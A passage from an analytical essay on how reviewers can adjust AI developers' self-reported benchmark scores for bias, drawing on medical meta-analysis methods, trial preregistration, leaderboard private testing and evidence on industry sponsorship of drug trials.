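Other biases, such as the 1.7-fold gap in education, grow with the size of the effect, so the reviewer should divide by them instead of subtracting. Percentage scores raise a related problem because they can't exceed 100. Taking 5 points off a score of 80% is plausible, but taking 5 points off 98% would more than triple the number of errors. If the reviewer adjusts the odds instead, the correction that lowers 80% to 75% lowers 98% to 97.4%.

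Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, take the size of the bias from past meta-analyses instead of from experts. They look at collections of meta-analyses that include both sound and flawed trials, and measure how far the flawed ones differ. Their model has three layers:

bias in one trial = average bias across all questions + deviation for this question + deviation for this trial

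The reviewer can then predict the bias of a flawed trial on a new question. Collecting more flawed trials on that question averages out the last term but not the first two, which limits what such trials can add. Welton and colleagues found that the gain in precision was likely to be low "however numerous or large their size". The ten developer-run tests are the extreme case, in which all of the uncertainty is shared. If only half of the variance of 36 were shared, the ten tests together would have a standard error of 4.5 instead of 6.0.

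Welton and colleagues add that flawed trials are worth including when sound trials provide little information. Sound evidence is often scarce for a newly released AI model, but this is also when the adjusted result depends most on the assumed bias.

The method needs many earlier comparisons. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* used 64 meta-analyses with 866 trials, all from reviews that included trials at low risk of bias as well as others. To do the same for AI, a reviewer could collect cases in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The reviewer could then estimate m from the average gap between their scores, and t from the spread of the gaps after allowing for chance. Reuel and colleagues found 180 such cases, though many lacked the settings a reviewer would need to tell whether the two tests were comparable. *Artificial General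 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outsiders' scores were often substantially lower than developers', which would make m positive for ordinary capability tests. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a low score, so m could be negative.

### Allowing for results that nobody published

Turner and colleagues leave out unpublished results and say that reviewers should deal with them first. Reviewers can do this with a selection model, among other methods, which adds to the usual meta-analysis an estimate of how likely a result was to be published, given what it showed.

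Suppose a developer has published ten test results, eight favourable ones that average 80 and two unfavourable ones that average 60. The published average is 76. If the developer published every favourable result but only 40% of the unfavourable ones, it obtained five unfavourable results in total. Assuming those five also average 60, the average of all 13 results would be (8 × 80 + 5 × 60) / 13, or about 72.

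In practice nobody knows the 40%. In medicine, reviewers can try to infer it from the pattern of published p-values, which measure how easily chance could have produced a result. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant, so if many published trials fall just below 0.05 and few just above it, the missing trials were probably not significant. Other methods, such as funnel plots, compare small studies with large ones.

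These methods often disagree. *No Need to Choose* reports that in simulations none of them performs best across a wide range of conditions, so it averages over several and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Reviewers can also try different degrees of selection and see when the conclusion changes. The statistician Copas proposed a model for this, which Carpenter, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009) judged useful in 80% of the meta-analyses they examined in *Empirical evaluation showed that the Copas selection model provided a useful summary*.

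AI benchmarks give these methods much less information. A score of 80% has no significance threshold to cross, and many benchmarks have a fixed number of questions, so there may be no small and large studies to compare. The reviewer would have to guess which results the developer preferred to publish. Selection models also work only if some unfavourable results have been published. If the developer had published none, the reweighting in the example would have no unfavourable results to give more weight to, and the average would stay at 80 however many were missing.

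### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics object that the adjustment makes a guess look like a measurement. Someone may quote the 71.4 without mentioning the 5 and the 6 used to calculate it, and another reviewer could have chosen different values. The table shows what would happen to the developer's 80 and the outsider's 70.

| Expected bias (m) | Uncertainty (t) | Combined score (standard error) | Developer's score alone (standard error) |
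|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.0 (1.8) | 80 (2.0) |
| 5 | 0 | 74.0 (1.8) | 75 (2.0) |
| 5 | 6 | 71.4 (3.4) | 75 (6.3) |
| 5 | 12 | 70.5 (3.8) | 75 (12.2) |
| −5 | 6 | 74.3 (3.4) | 85 (6.3) |

Reversing the direction of the expected bias changes the answer by about 3 points when there is an outside score and by 10 when there isn't. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger when all the evidence comes from the developer.

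Experts may also be unable to judge the size of a bias. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, used a model like Welton's to pick pairs of trials on the same question, one with high estimated bias and one with low. They gave assessors descriptions of the trials and asked which was more biased. In 68% of the judgements, the assessors called the two equally biased. When they chose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time about blinding but only 56% of the time about missing data (guessing would give 50% for either). Each pair had three assessors, and all three agreed on the overall risk of bias in only 32% of pairs.

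The test was hard because the assessors had only summaries and could not say how much more biased one trial was than another. No one knows the true bias in these trials either, so the model may have been wrong where it disagreed with the experts. But if specialists in trial methods struggle to rank two trials, a reviewer who estimates a developer's bias at 5 points rather than 10 is probably guessing.

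More elaborate models still rely on guesswork. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, reanalysed 76 studies of co-teaching, in which two or more teachers share a class. An ordinary meta-analysis found a small benefit of 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.20). They then allowed for the possibility that many of the studies were biased, using four different assumptions about how many. Under each assumption, the benefit shrank to around zero and the interval widened.

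The estimated share of biased studies depended heavily on which assumption the model used. The interval was 13% to 88% under the weakest assumption and 59% to 80% under the strongest. The data were the same each time, so the narrower interval came from the assumption. In a simulation with a known answer, the model recovered the true effect under all four assumptions, but only the strongest gave an interval that contained the true share of biased studies.

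Defenders reply that a reviewer who makes no adjustment has also chosen values for m and t, by setting both to zero. Turner and colleagues (2020) call this "an extremely strong opinion". A reviewer who excludes every company study makes an equally strong assumption in the other direction, by treating t as infinite. The first row of the table is therefore no more neutral than the others, and it is among the least plausible for a developer that chose, ran and reported its own test.

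This reply is convincing about t but less so about m. A reviewer who can't tell whether a developer's score is too high or too low can set m at zero and still widen the interval. With m = 0 and t = 6, the two scores in the example combine to 72.9, much closer to the fully adjusted 71.4 than to the unadjusted 78, so most of the correction comes from treating the developer's score as less certain than its standard error implies.

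If there is no outside test, the reviewer can ask how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a developer reports a score of 40 on a test of dangerous capabilities and takes precautions only at 60. Its conclusion that it needs no precautions is wrong if the model could have scored at least 20 points higher. Readers can then consider whether better prompts, more attempts or more computing power could plausibly add 20 points, which is easier to argue about than an exact value for m.

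In the anti-D example, the four assessors estimated the biases separately and arrived at similar odds ratios, between 0.25 and 0.31, but all four had co-written the paper. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues recommend that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance, and that the assessors' checklists and estimates be public so that anyone can rerun the analysis with other values. A developer would then have to raise any objection to the assessors before knowing how much they would adjust its score.

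## The view that tests should be registered before they are run

Supporters of registration want developers to put a dated plan on record before they run a test. A developer could then no longer quietly choose the outcome measure, settings or pass mark after seeing the scores. It would have fewer chances to introduce bias, so reviewers would have less to estimate.

In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue that AI developers have much the same incentive as drug companies to report good results, so medicine's remedy of registering trials in advance is worth copying. They looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies had chosen the tests they reported, or whether they had run others.

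### Plans, registered reports and duties to publish

A registered plan, or preregistration, is a dated record of a study's question, methods and analysis. Researchers submit it to a public repository before they collect data, and can usually keep it private until they choose to release it. They may still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did.

With a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before there are any results and agrees to publish whatever the outcome. Researchers then have no incentive to find something striking, and the journal can't reject the paper because the results are dull. Developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can make them that promise.

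Reviewers can register their own plans too, which stops them from choosing which studies to include after seeing the results. Reuel and colleagues did this for the review of 52 papers behind their reporting scheme. So did *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on what AI models can do, which also lists its departures from the plan. According to the paper, the plan predates the posted manuscript, but a reader would also want to know whether it predates the analysis.

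A duty to publish applies after the study is over. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial register, within a year of finishing, as *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* explains. If trials only have to be registered, readers learn that a trial took place but not what it found, while a sponsor who only has to publish can decide afterwards which outcome was the main one.

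### What registration did in medicine

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) shows how much an early record can reveal. Companies seeking approval for a drug have to tell the FDA about their trials and main outcomes in advance, so the agency's files work as a register. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist (and not the Turner who models bias), and his colleagues searched for papers matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

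The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in a journal. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to favour the drug, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. One of the researchers told The Carlat Report that the average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an exaggeration of 32%. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

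Committing to a plan didn't stop these companies. Few doctors read FDA reviews, so the early record was useful only once outsiders had compared it with the papers, sometimes many years after the trial.

Public registration might do better. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 trials from 2000 on, all of which were registered before publication, only 2 did.

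Kaplan and Irvin also checked what researchers in the later trials could have reported if they had been free to choose the outcome. In 12 of the 25 trials, some other heart-related measure had improved significantly, so nearly half might have been reported as successes, not far below the 57% of the earlier period.

Kaplan and Irvin don't credit registration with the whole fall. Much else changed around 2000, including the institute's own part in designing and running the trials, and they doubt that the result carries over to industry-sponsored trials. Their list also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, so researchers must have registered those trials after planning had begun, and often after the trial itself had started. Registration could still have fixed the main outcome before the results came in, but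 most of the later trials weren't registered as early as the comparison suggests.

Someone also needs to check published results against the register. *COMPare*, by Ben Goldacre and colleagues, checked the reported outcomes against the planned ones in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of the 67 trials, 58 had dropped or added outcomes without saying so, although all five journals endorsed a standard that requires authors to declare any change. Many of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes and need not have altered a trial's conclusion. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

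Some editors objected to the exercise itself. *COMPare* reproduces one reply, which said that planning outcomes in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship", since plans can turn out to be wrong. That is true, and the standard allows for it, but Goldacre complained that the authors had changed their outcomes without saying so.

Registration has not removed the difference in results between industry-funded and publicly funded trials. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) covers 13,238 completed trials with posted results. The odds of a statistically significant main outcome were 1.39 times as high for industry-funded trials as for publicly funded ones (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.54). If 17% of publicly funded trials had such a result, about 22% of industry-funded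 trials would. In psychiatry, however, the sponsorship effect was smaller among preregistered trials.

The odds were also 1.53 times as high if someone had edited the main outcome after the trial ended. This is weaker evidence of outcome switching than it sounds, because more than 90% of the entries had such an edit, and Ramagopalan and colleagues concede that some edits only changed the wording. In an earlier count of the whole register, *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, about 36% of industry-funded trials had a changed main outcome, compared with 29% of publicly funded ones. If a register for AI tests let developers edit their entries freely, readers would need every old version and a reason for each change to tell switched outcomes from rewording.

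### What a registry for AI tests would record

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for academic studies. Researchers name the exact version of the model, because a company can update a model without renaming it. They also state the settings, the limits on length and time, and how often they may retry a failed run. A registry of developers' tests would need more than this. The table shows what a developer might enter for a test of dangerous biological skills.

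| Item | Example of an entry | What the developer can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Digital fingerprint of the final checkpoint, without safeguards | Report whichever checkpoint gave the most convenient score |
| Test version | Version 2, all 200 questions, more than one correct answer possible | Switch to another format or drop questions |
| Elicitation budget | Web search, 100,000 tokens a question, at least two weeks' work on prompts | Make too little effort to draw out the skill |
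| Number of attempts | Five a question, reporting the average and the best | Report only the more convenient of the two |
| Threshold | An average of 60 triggers precautions | Move the pass mark |
| Stopping rule | Stop when three successive changes to the prompt each add less than a point | Stop as soon as the score suits |
| Earlier runs | Every previous run of this test on this model, with scores | Present a rehearsed test as a first attempt |

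The budget and the stopping rule must depend on which result the developer would prefer. If a high score helps sell the model, the plan should cap the number of attempts. If a low score would let the developer take fewer precautions, the plan should require a minimum amount of effort, because a cap would only help the developer get that low score.

Developers may not want to publish such a plan, especially if the test concerns weapons. They could instead publish a fingerprint of it, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the plan changes the fingerprint, so a developer can keep the plan private and later prove that it hasn't been altered. PRML, a free tool, computes a fingerprint from nine details of a planned test and has an independent service timestamp it. Its founder, who was raising money for it on Manifund, claims only that it proves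 "the bar was locked first".

A developer could still misuse fingerprints by registering ten secret plans, each with a different threshold, and revealing only the one that its model passed. To prevent this, the registry would have to show how many plans each developer had registered for each model, and the developer would eventually have to reveal all of them, even if only to a regulator.

Registration also can't fix a badly chosen test. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that planning in advance doesn't guarantee that researchers are measuring the right thing. If OpenAI had registered its multiple-choice virology test before comparing o3 with o1, the format would have been just as likely to hide an improvement. But reviewers would have known that OpenAI hadn't picked the format after seeing both sets of scores, and someone could have objected to it before the comparison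 was run.

### AI tests that researchers have registered

A few researchers already register their tests in advance. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass marks and grading programs in a file for each part of the study, then gave three models five trials each. Software checked the file's fingerprint whenever anyone changed the project, and stopped a run if the company's server returned a model other than the planned one. The study's rule was to leave the original file in place even if someone later found a flaw in a criterion.

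*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists its registered experiments, including one that found nothing, two whose results did not support the prediction, and one not yet run. A published list like this would help a reviewer using ROB-ME because it includes the empty entries from the start. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reprints its four plans in full with their dated amendments. Its author admits not logging the prompts and settings for one part of the work, which shows that a detailed plan doesn't guarantee a full record of what happened.

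*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its method on 14 existing models, registered the final version on 25 March 2026, and committed to testing models that four companies had not yet released. Six eligible models later came out. Nobody outside the companies could have tried the method on those models before registration, so readers don't have to trust the researchers about what they did beforehand. The method doesn't constrain a developer in the same way, because a developer has access to its own next model months before everyone else.

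Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) of Iterate.ai, a company that supplies AI to businesses, provide a partial example from industry. In *IB²*, they ran a sealed set of 128 office tasks on eleven systems, following a plan that they locked with a digital fingerprint. One model scored 26 through one hosting service and 62 through another. A check they completed on 13 August, more than two weeks after those runs, showed that the first service accepted only four images at a time, though some tasks needed 13, and that the second cut off long answers. They disclose this timing and report that only one service, a third, passed the full check before its run. Readers can use the dates to tell which exclusions came before the scores, but nobody outside the company can inspect the tasks because they are private.

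According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations without lowering their quality. But no developer appears to have publicly registered a test of dangerous capabilities before running it on its own frontier model.

### Safety frameworks as partial protocols

Developers do commit to something in advance, because they usually publish a safety framework before they test their next model. The framework's thresholds resemble the part of a trial protocol that names the main outcome.

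Most of the rest of the protocol is missing. Anthropic had to interpret its experts' median score of 2 out of 4 to decide whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the company's weapons threshold, CB-2. A registered plan would have included the higher number that Mowshowitz asked for. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for it in their reporting standard, but only after the test.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's first version, published in December 2023, graded models on persuasion as well as weapons, hacking and autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the categories it tracks and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before first applying one of its security standards to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The capability threshold that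 triggered the standard stayed the same, but the standard became easier to meet.

Both companies published their new versions, as Goldacre's team asked trial researchers to do. A change may also be sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative two years later. Reviewers should consider when a threshold was changed, because a developer can't know whom a change will help if it makes it long before the model exists. If the developer changed the threshold while its staff were looking at early scores, the review should include the old threshold beside the new one.

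### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of this. Developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

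The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to the code requires signatories' tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They need to publish only summaries of these, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, so the AI Office should see much more than the public does. Two of its staff helped to write *PREP-Eval*, so at least some people there have thought about registration.

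Neither set of rules requires a developer to publicly register a test plan before the run or to publish a list of every test it ran. A company can follow both without telling readers whether the score in its system card came from the first attempt or the thirtieth.

### Rehearsing in private

Registration suits drug trials partly because they are hard to run in secret. A trial takes years, costs millions and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so many people would know if a company ran it first and registered it afterwards. But an AI developer can run a benchmark overnight on its own computers, see the score and then register a plan that it knows will succeed.

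An evaluator could finish a study and then register the plan as if the study had not yet been run, which Carro and colleagues call covert "post-registration". They suggest that outsiders comment on the plan, because an evaluator who has already finished the study can't easily accept even a small change. This works well for an expensive study with human experts, but it is a weak defence for a benchmark, because the developer can run it again with the change.

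Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how private attempts can affect a published score. Visitors to its website ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked unreleased models on the site from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could see how each variant did and publish only the best result. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and felt that the leaderboard had treated its own models unfairly.

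Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose every variant has a true score of 80, and each measured score has a standard error of 2, with errors independent across variants.

| Private attempts | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 83.1 |
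| 27 | 84.0 |
| 50 | 84.5 |

The published standard error would still be 2, so readers could not tell from the report that anything was wrong. The same trick can also make a score look too low. If a model's true score on a test of dangerous capabilities is 62 and precautions start at 60, the lowest of ten attempts would average about 59.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

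In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added up to 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. That objection is fair, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about the simulation, giving a gain of 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

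The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The margins in the experiment with identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, so choosing the best of 27 equally good models would add roughly 20 points to the winner's score. Both the standard error and the gain shrink with more votes. LMArena added that the luck disappears as visitors cast fresh votes after a model's release, which is correct if the company releases the model it tested. Singh and colleagues say this was not guaranteed in the period they studied.

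If the variants really differ, choosing the best one also improves the product, as LMArena said in its defence. Readers still need to know how many variants the developer tested, because a model chosen from 27 may be especially good at pleasing LMArena's visitors.

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and forbid companies to withdraw any. The leaderboard has adopted only part of this proposal. Its April 2026 policy, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. The leaderboard marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the process, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

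### Logged and supervised runs

Supporters of registration can reply that whoever operates a test can log every attempt, so a registry need not rely on a developer's word about earlier runs. Arena knows how many variants each company has entered, and could publish that number beside each score without revealing anything about the models.

Registration is harder to check when the developer has its own copy of the questions. PRML can show that a plan existed at a certain time, but can't yet connect the plan to evidence from the run that followed. A developer could leave unfavorable runs out of a log kept on its own computers, unless an outsider checked the log against the company's computing records. The embedded evaluators that Charnock and colleagues propose would be well placed to do that.

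Controlling the questions may be easier. NIST, the US standards institute, opened a testing programme in July 2026 in which developers never see the data, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. NIST mainly wants to keep the questions out of training data, but this also stops developers from rehearsing on them. The programme is voluntary and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026), so it doesn't yet cover the claims that matter most in a system card.

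Developers have a good reason to test privately, since they need to know during training whether a model is becoming dangerous. Carro and colleagues suggest dividing the tests in advance into one set for checking progress during development and another for the finished model. A developer could then run the first set as often as it liked, while an outside body held the second and allowed one registered run. For dangerous capabilities, that body would need access to the version of the model without safeguards and would have to keep writing new questions, because the developer could keep any question sent to its computers.

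## Does funding predict results in drug trials once the methods are equal?

If a drug's maker and a university tested the same drug equally well, Bero would still expect the maker's trials to show better results for the drug. Sterne would expect this mainly if the maker had not published its disappointing trials. Reviewers who care most about the sponsor's control would expect it mainly where the maker had a say in the trial.

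Researchers have compared thousands of drug trials, and their findings seem at first to conflict. Company-funded studies favour the product clearly more often than other studies do, but the largest published comparison of similar trials found almost no average difference in effect size.

### How often company studies favour the product

The 2017 meta-analysis that Bero cites is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. She wrote it with four others, including Andreas Lundh, who later helped design TACIT. They gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

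They used the risk ratio, which is the share of company studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

| Feature | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
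| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

If half of the other studies favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company studies did. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The 0.83 figure means that company studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' did. This is somewhat at odds with Bero's later review of spin, in which nine studies tested for a link between spin and industry and found none.

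Standard ratings of study methods did not explain the difference in results. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, and the reviewers found no difference in randomisation, allocation concealment, follow-up or selective reporting. The reviewers concluded that the standard ratings miss an industry bias.

That conclusion doesn't follow unless the two groups of studies were otherwise alike, and many of the 75 papers compared trials of different drugs. A company may pay mostly for trials of its more promising products, or test them against weaker rivals. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) shows how much this can matter. The main result was positive in 85% of the industry-funded trials, compared with 67% of the rest. The gap of 18 percentage points shrank to 14 among trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, and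 to 9 among those that used a placebo or no comparison. Neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 of the trials had no industry funding, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

Trial size can mislead in a similar way. Bero explained in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that one of the Cochrane analyses compared how often results were statistically significant. Suppose a drug's true odds ratio is 0.67. A trial the size of the maker's in the earlier example (standard error about 0.2) would find a significant benefit about 50% of the time, and one the size of the university's (standard error 0.4) about 17% of the time, so the maker's results would look about three times as favourable on this measure even without bias.

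Comparing effect sizes would avoid this problem. Nineteen of the 75 papers did so, but they reported their data too differently for the reviewers to pool the results.

### Comparing trials within the same meta-analysis

Researchers can remove much of the confounding with a meta-epidemiological study. They compare company-funded trials with the others within each of many meta-analyses, then average the differences, much as Welton and colleagues did with flawed trials. The trials in a meta-analysis test similar treatments for the same condition, so a company's choice of drug can explain less of the difference. Researchers report the average as a ratio of odds ratios, which is below 1 if company-funded trials look more favourable.

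*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials.

| Studies pooled | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.06 |
| Those that examined commercial funding as such | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 |
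| Those that examined the risk that the funder influenced the trial | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

Funding alone made no detectable difference to the results, but when the funder could influence the trial, the effects were exaggerated by 12% on average. A drug with a true odds ratio of 0.80 would then appear to have one of about 0.70.

This is the best evidence for judging funders by their role, but the two lower rows come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them could reflect the treatments or the period that each set covered. Classifying the same trials both ways would be a better test. Two of the researchers, Lundh and Hróbjartsson, also built TACIT on the distinction between funding and influence, though the team had planned the comparison in advance. The team asked for confirmation, partly because the overall result differed from what earlier research had suggested.

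A larger project called COMFIT may answer this question. Its researchers obtained the original data, some of it previously unpublished, from 17 meta-epidemiological studies covering 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. So far they have reported only a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues). That figure comes from the largest of the 17 studies, which contributes about a fifth of the data.

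The preliminary figure concerns commercial funding in general and is in the opposite direction from the 1.06 in the 2023 review. It comes from a single component study, and the two projects may share some trials. In COMFIT, 35% of trials did not report who had paid for them, and more data of the same kind won't fill that gap. Cochrane Denmark's *Annual Report 2025* listed the main publication as expected in 2026, but the final result does not seem to have appeared yet.

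### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Trials in the same meta-analysis may compare a drug with different alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this by comparing only trials of the same pair of drugs.

For example, Wyeth, which introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of them, but in only one of three similar trials with other funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials with the same standard outcomes. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the example proves little without data on other pairs of drugs.

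Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had paid for the trial, had ties to an author, or had supplied the data through its website, so in a trial of two companies' drugs, one could be sponsored and the other not.

For example, in trials involving paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on the placebo, a benefit of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, a benefit of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine is the difference between the two benefits, or 14 points. The sponsorship effect favoured the sponsor in 31 of the 42 drug combinations whose sponsorship varied.

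Oostrom then combined all the pairs in one regression:

reported efficacy = b × (1 if sponsored, 0 if not) + average for this drug in this pair + adjustments for year and rating scale + error

The second term makes the comparison fair. A good drug raises its own average, and a weak rival changes the average for that pair, so neither can inflate b. Only pairs whose sponsorship varied help estimate b.

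The estimate of b was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. The average drug was 0.35 standard deviations better than the placebo or the weakest drug in its comparison, so the estimated effect of sponsorship was about half the average drug's advantage. The standard deviation here measures the spread between groups of patients, not individual patients, so the 0.17 does not convert directly into a ratio of odds ratios. A sponsored drug was also more likely to rank first in its trial, by 28 percentage points on a base of 39%.

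Differences in the trials' visible methods explain little of this. Within a pair, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients, but they did not differ detectably in size, length, dose or severity of illness. Adjusting for all these features except timing left the effect at 0.16, and adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market left it at 0.14. Oostrom could not check some other features that might matter, such as what other illnesses patients had or how closely staff monitored them.

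Oostrom also found a smaller effect when giving larger trials more weight. It was 0.10 on a base of 0.30, which is a third of the average advantage instead of half. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09, which could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore mainly about antidepressants, where doctors rate patients' symptoms, which leaves more room for judgement than a laboratory test does.

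### What happens when unpublished trials are added

Oostrom's main estimate leaves out unpublished trials, but data from 77 of them were available. These data show that a result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely when the drug was sponsored. For other drugs, the increase was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Adding the missing trials should therefore shrink the sponsorship effect. How far it shrinks depends on how many are missing.

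| Assumption | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, stands for four | About 90% |

The number four comes from ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 23% of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered there between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. To reach the 90%, Oostrom had to assume that the missing trials resembled the known unpublished ones and count each of those 19 times. The fourfold ratio also comes from a period when the sponsorship effect was already smaller, and it may not hold for the older trials that produced most of the effect. Oostrom calls the exercise a rough calculation with large margins of error. Unpublished trials explain part of the effect and may explain nearly all of it, but the data are not enough to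 determine how much.

If non-publication is the main cause, registration should help. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later ones. It was 0.19 in unregistered trials and roughly zero in registered ones. This second comparison is weaker, because only 12% of the sample was registered and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Oostrom also could not separate the effect of registration from that of other changes in the same years, including the US law that requires sponsors to post results.

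### Researchers with ties to the company

A trial's lead researchers may have financial ties to the drug's maker even if the maker doesn't pay for the trial. Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators' financial ties come under close scrutiny* describes a study of 195 drug trials by Ahn and colleagues. Of the 132 trials whose lead researchers had ties, 103 (78%) had positive results, compared with 33 of the other 63 (52%). After adjustment for funding source and sample size, the odds of a positive result were still more than three times as high for trials whose lead researchers had ties.

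Industry funding, by contrast, showed no association with the results in the adjusted analysis. This doesn't rule out an effect of funding. Lundh points out in *The ties that bind*, an editorial published with the study, that researchers with ties often run industry-funded trials, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Earlier studies of authors' ties had also produced conflicting results. A company may prefer researchers whose previous trials of similar drugs went well, in which case the ties would predict good results without causing them.

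The pattern isn't universal either. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), which covers 178 hand surgery trials, reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

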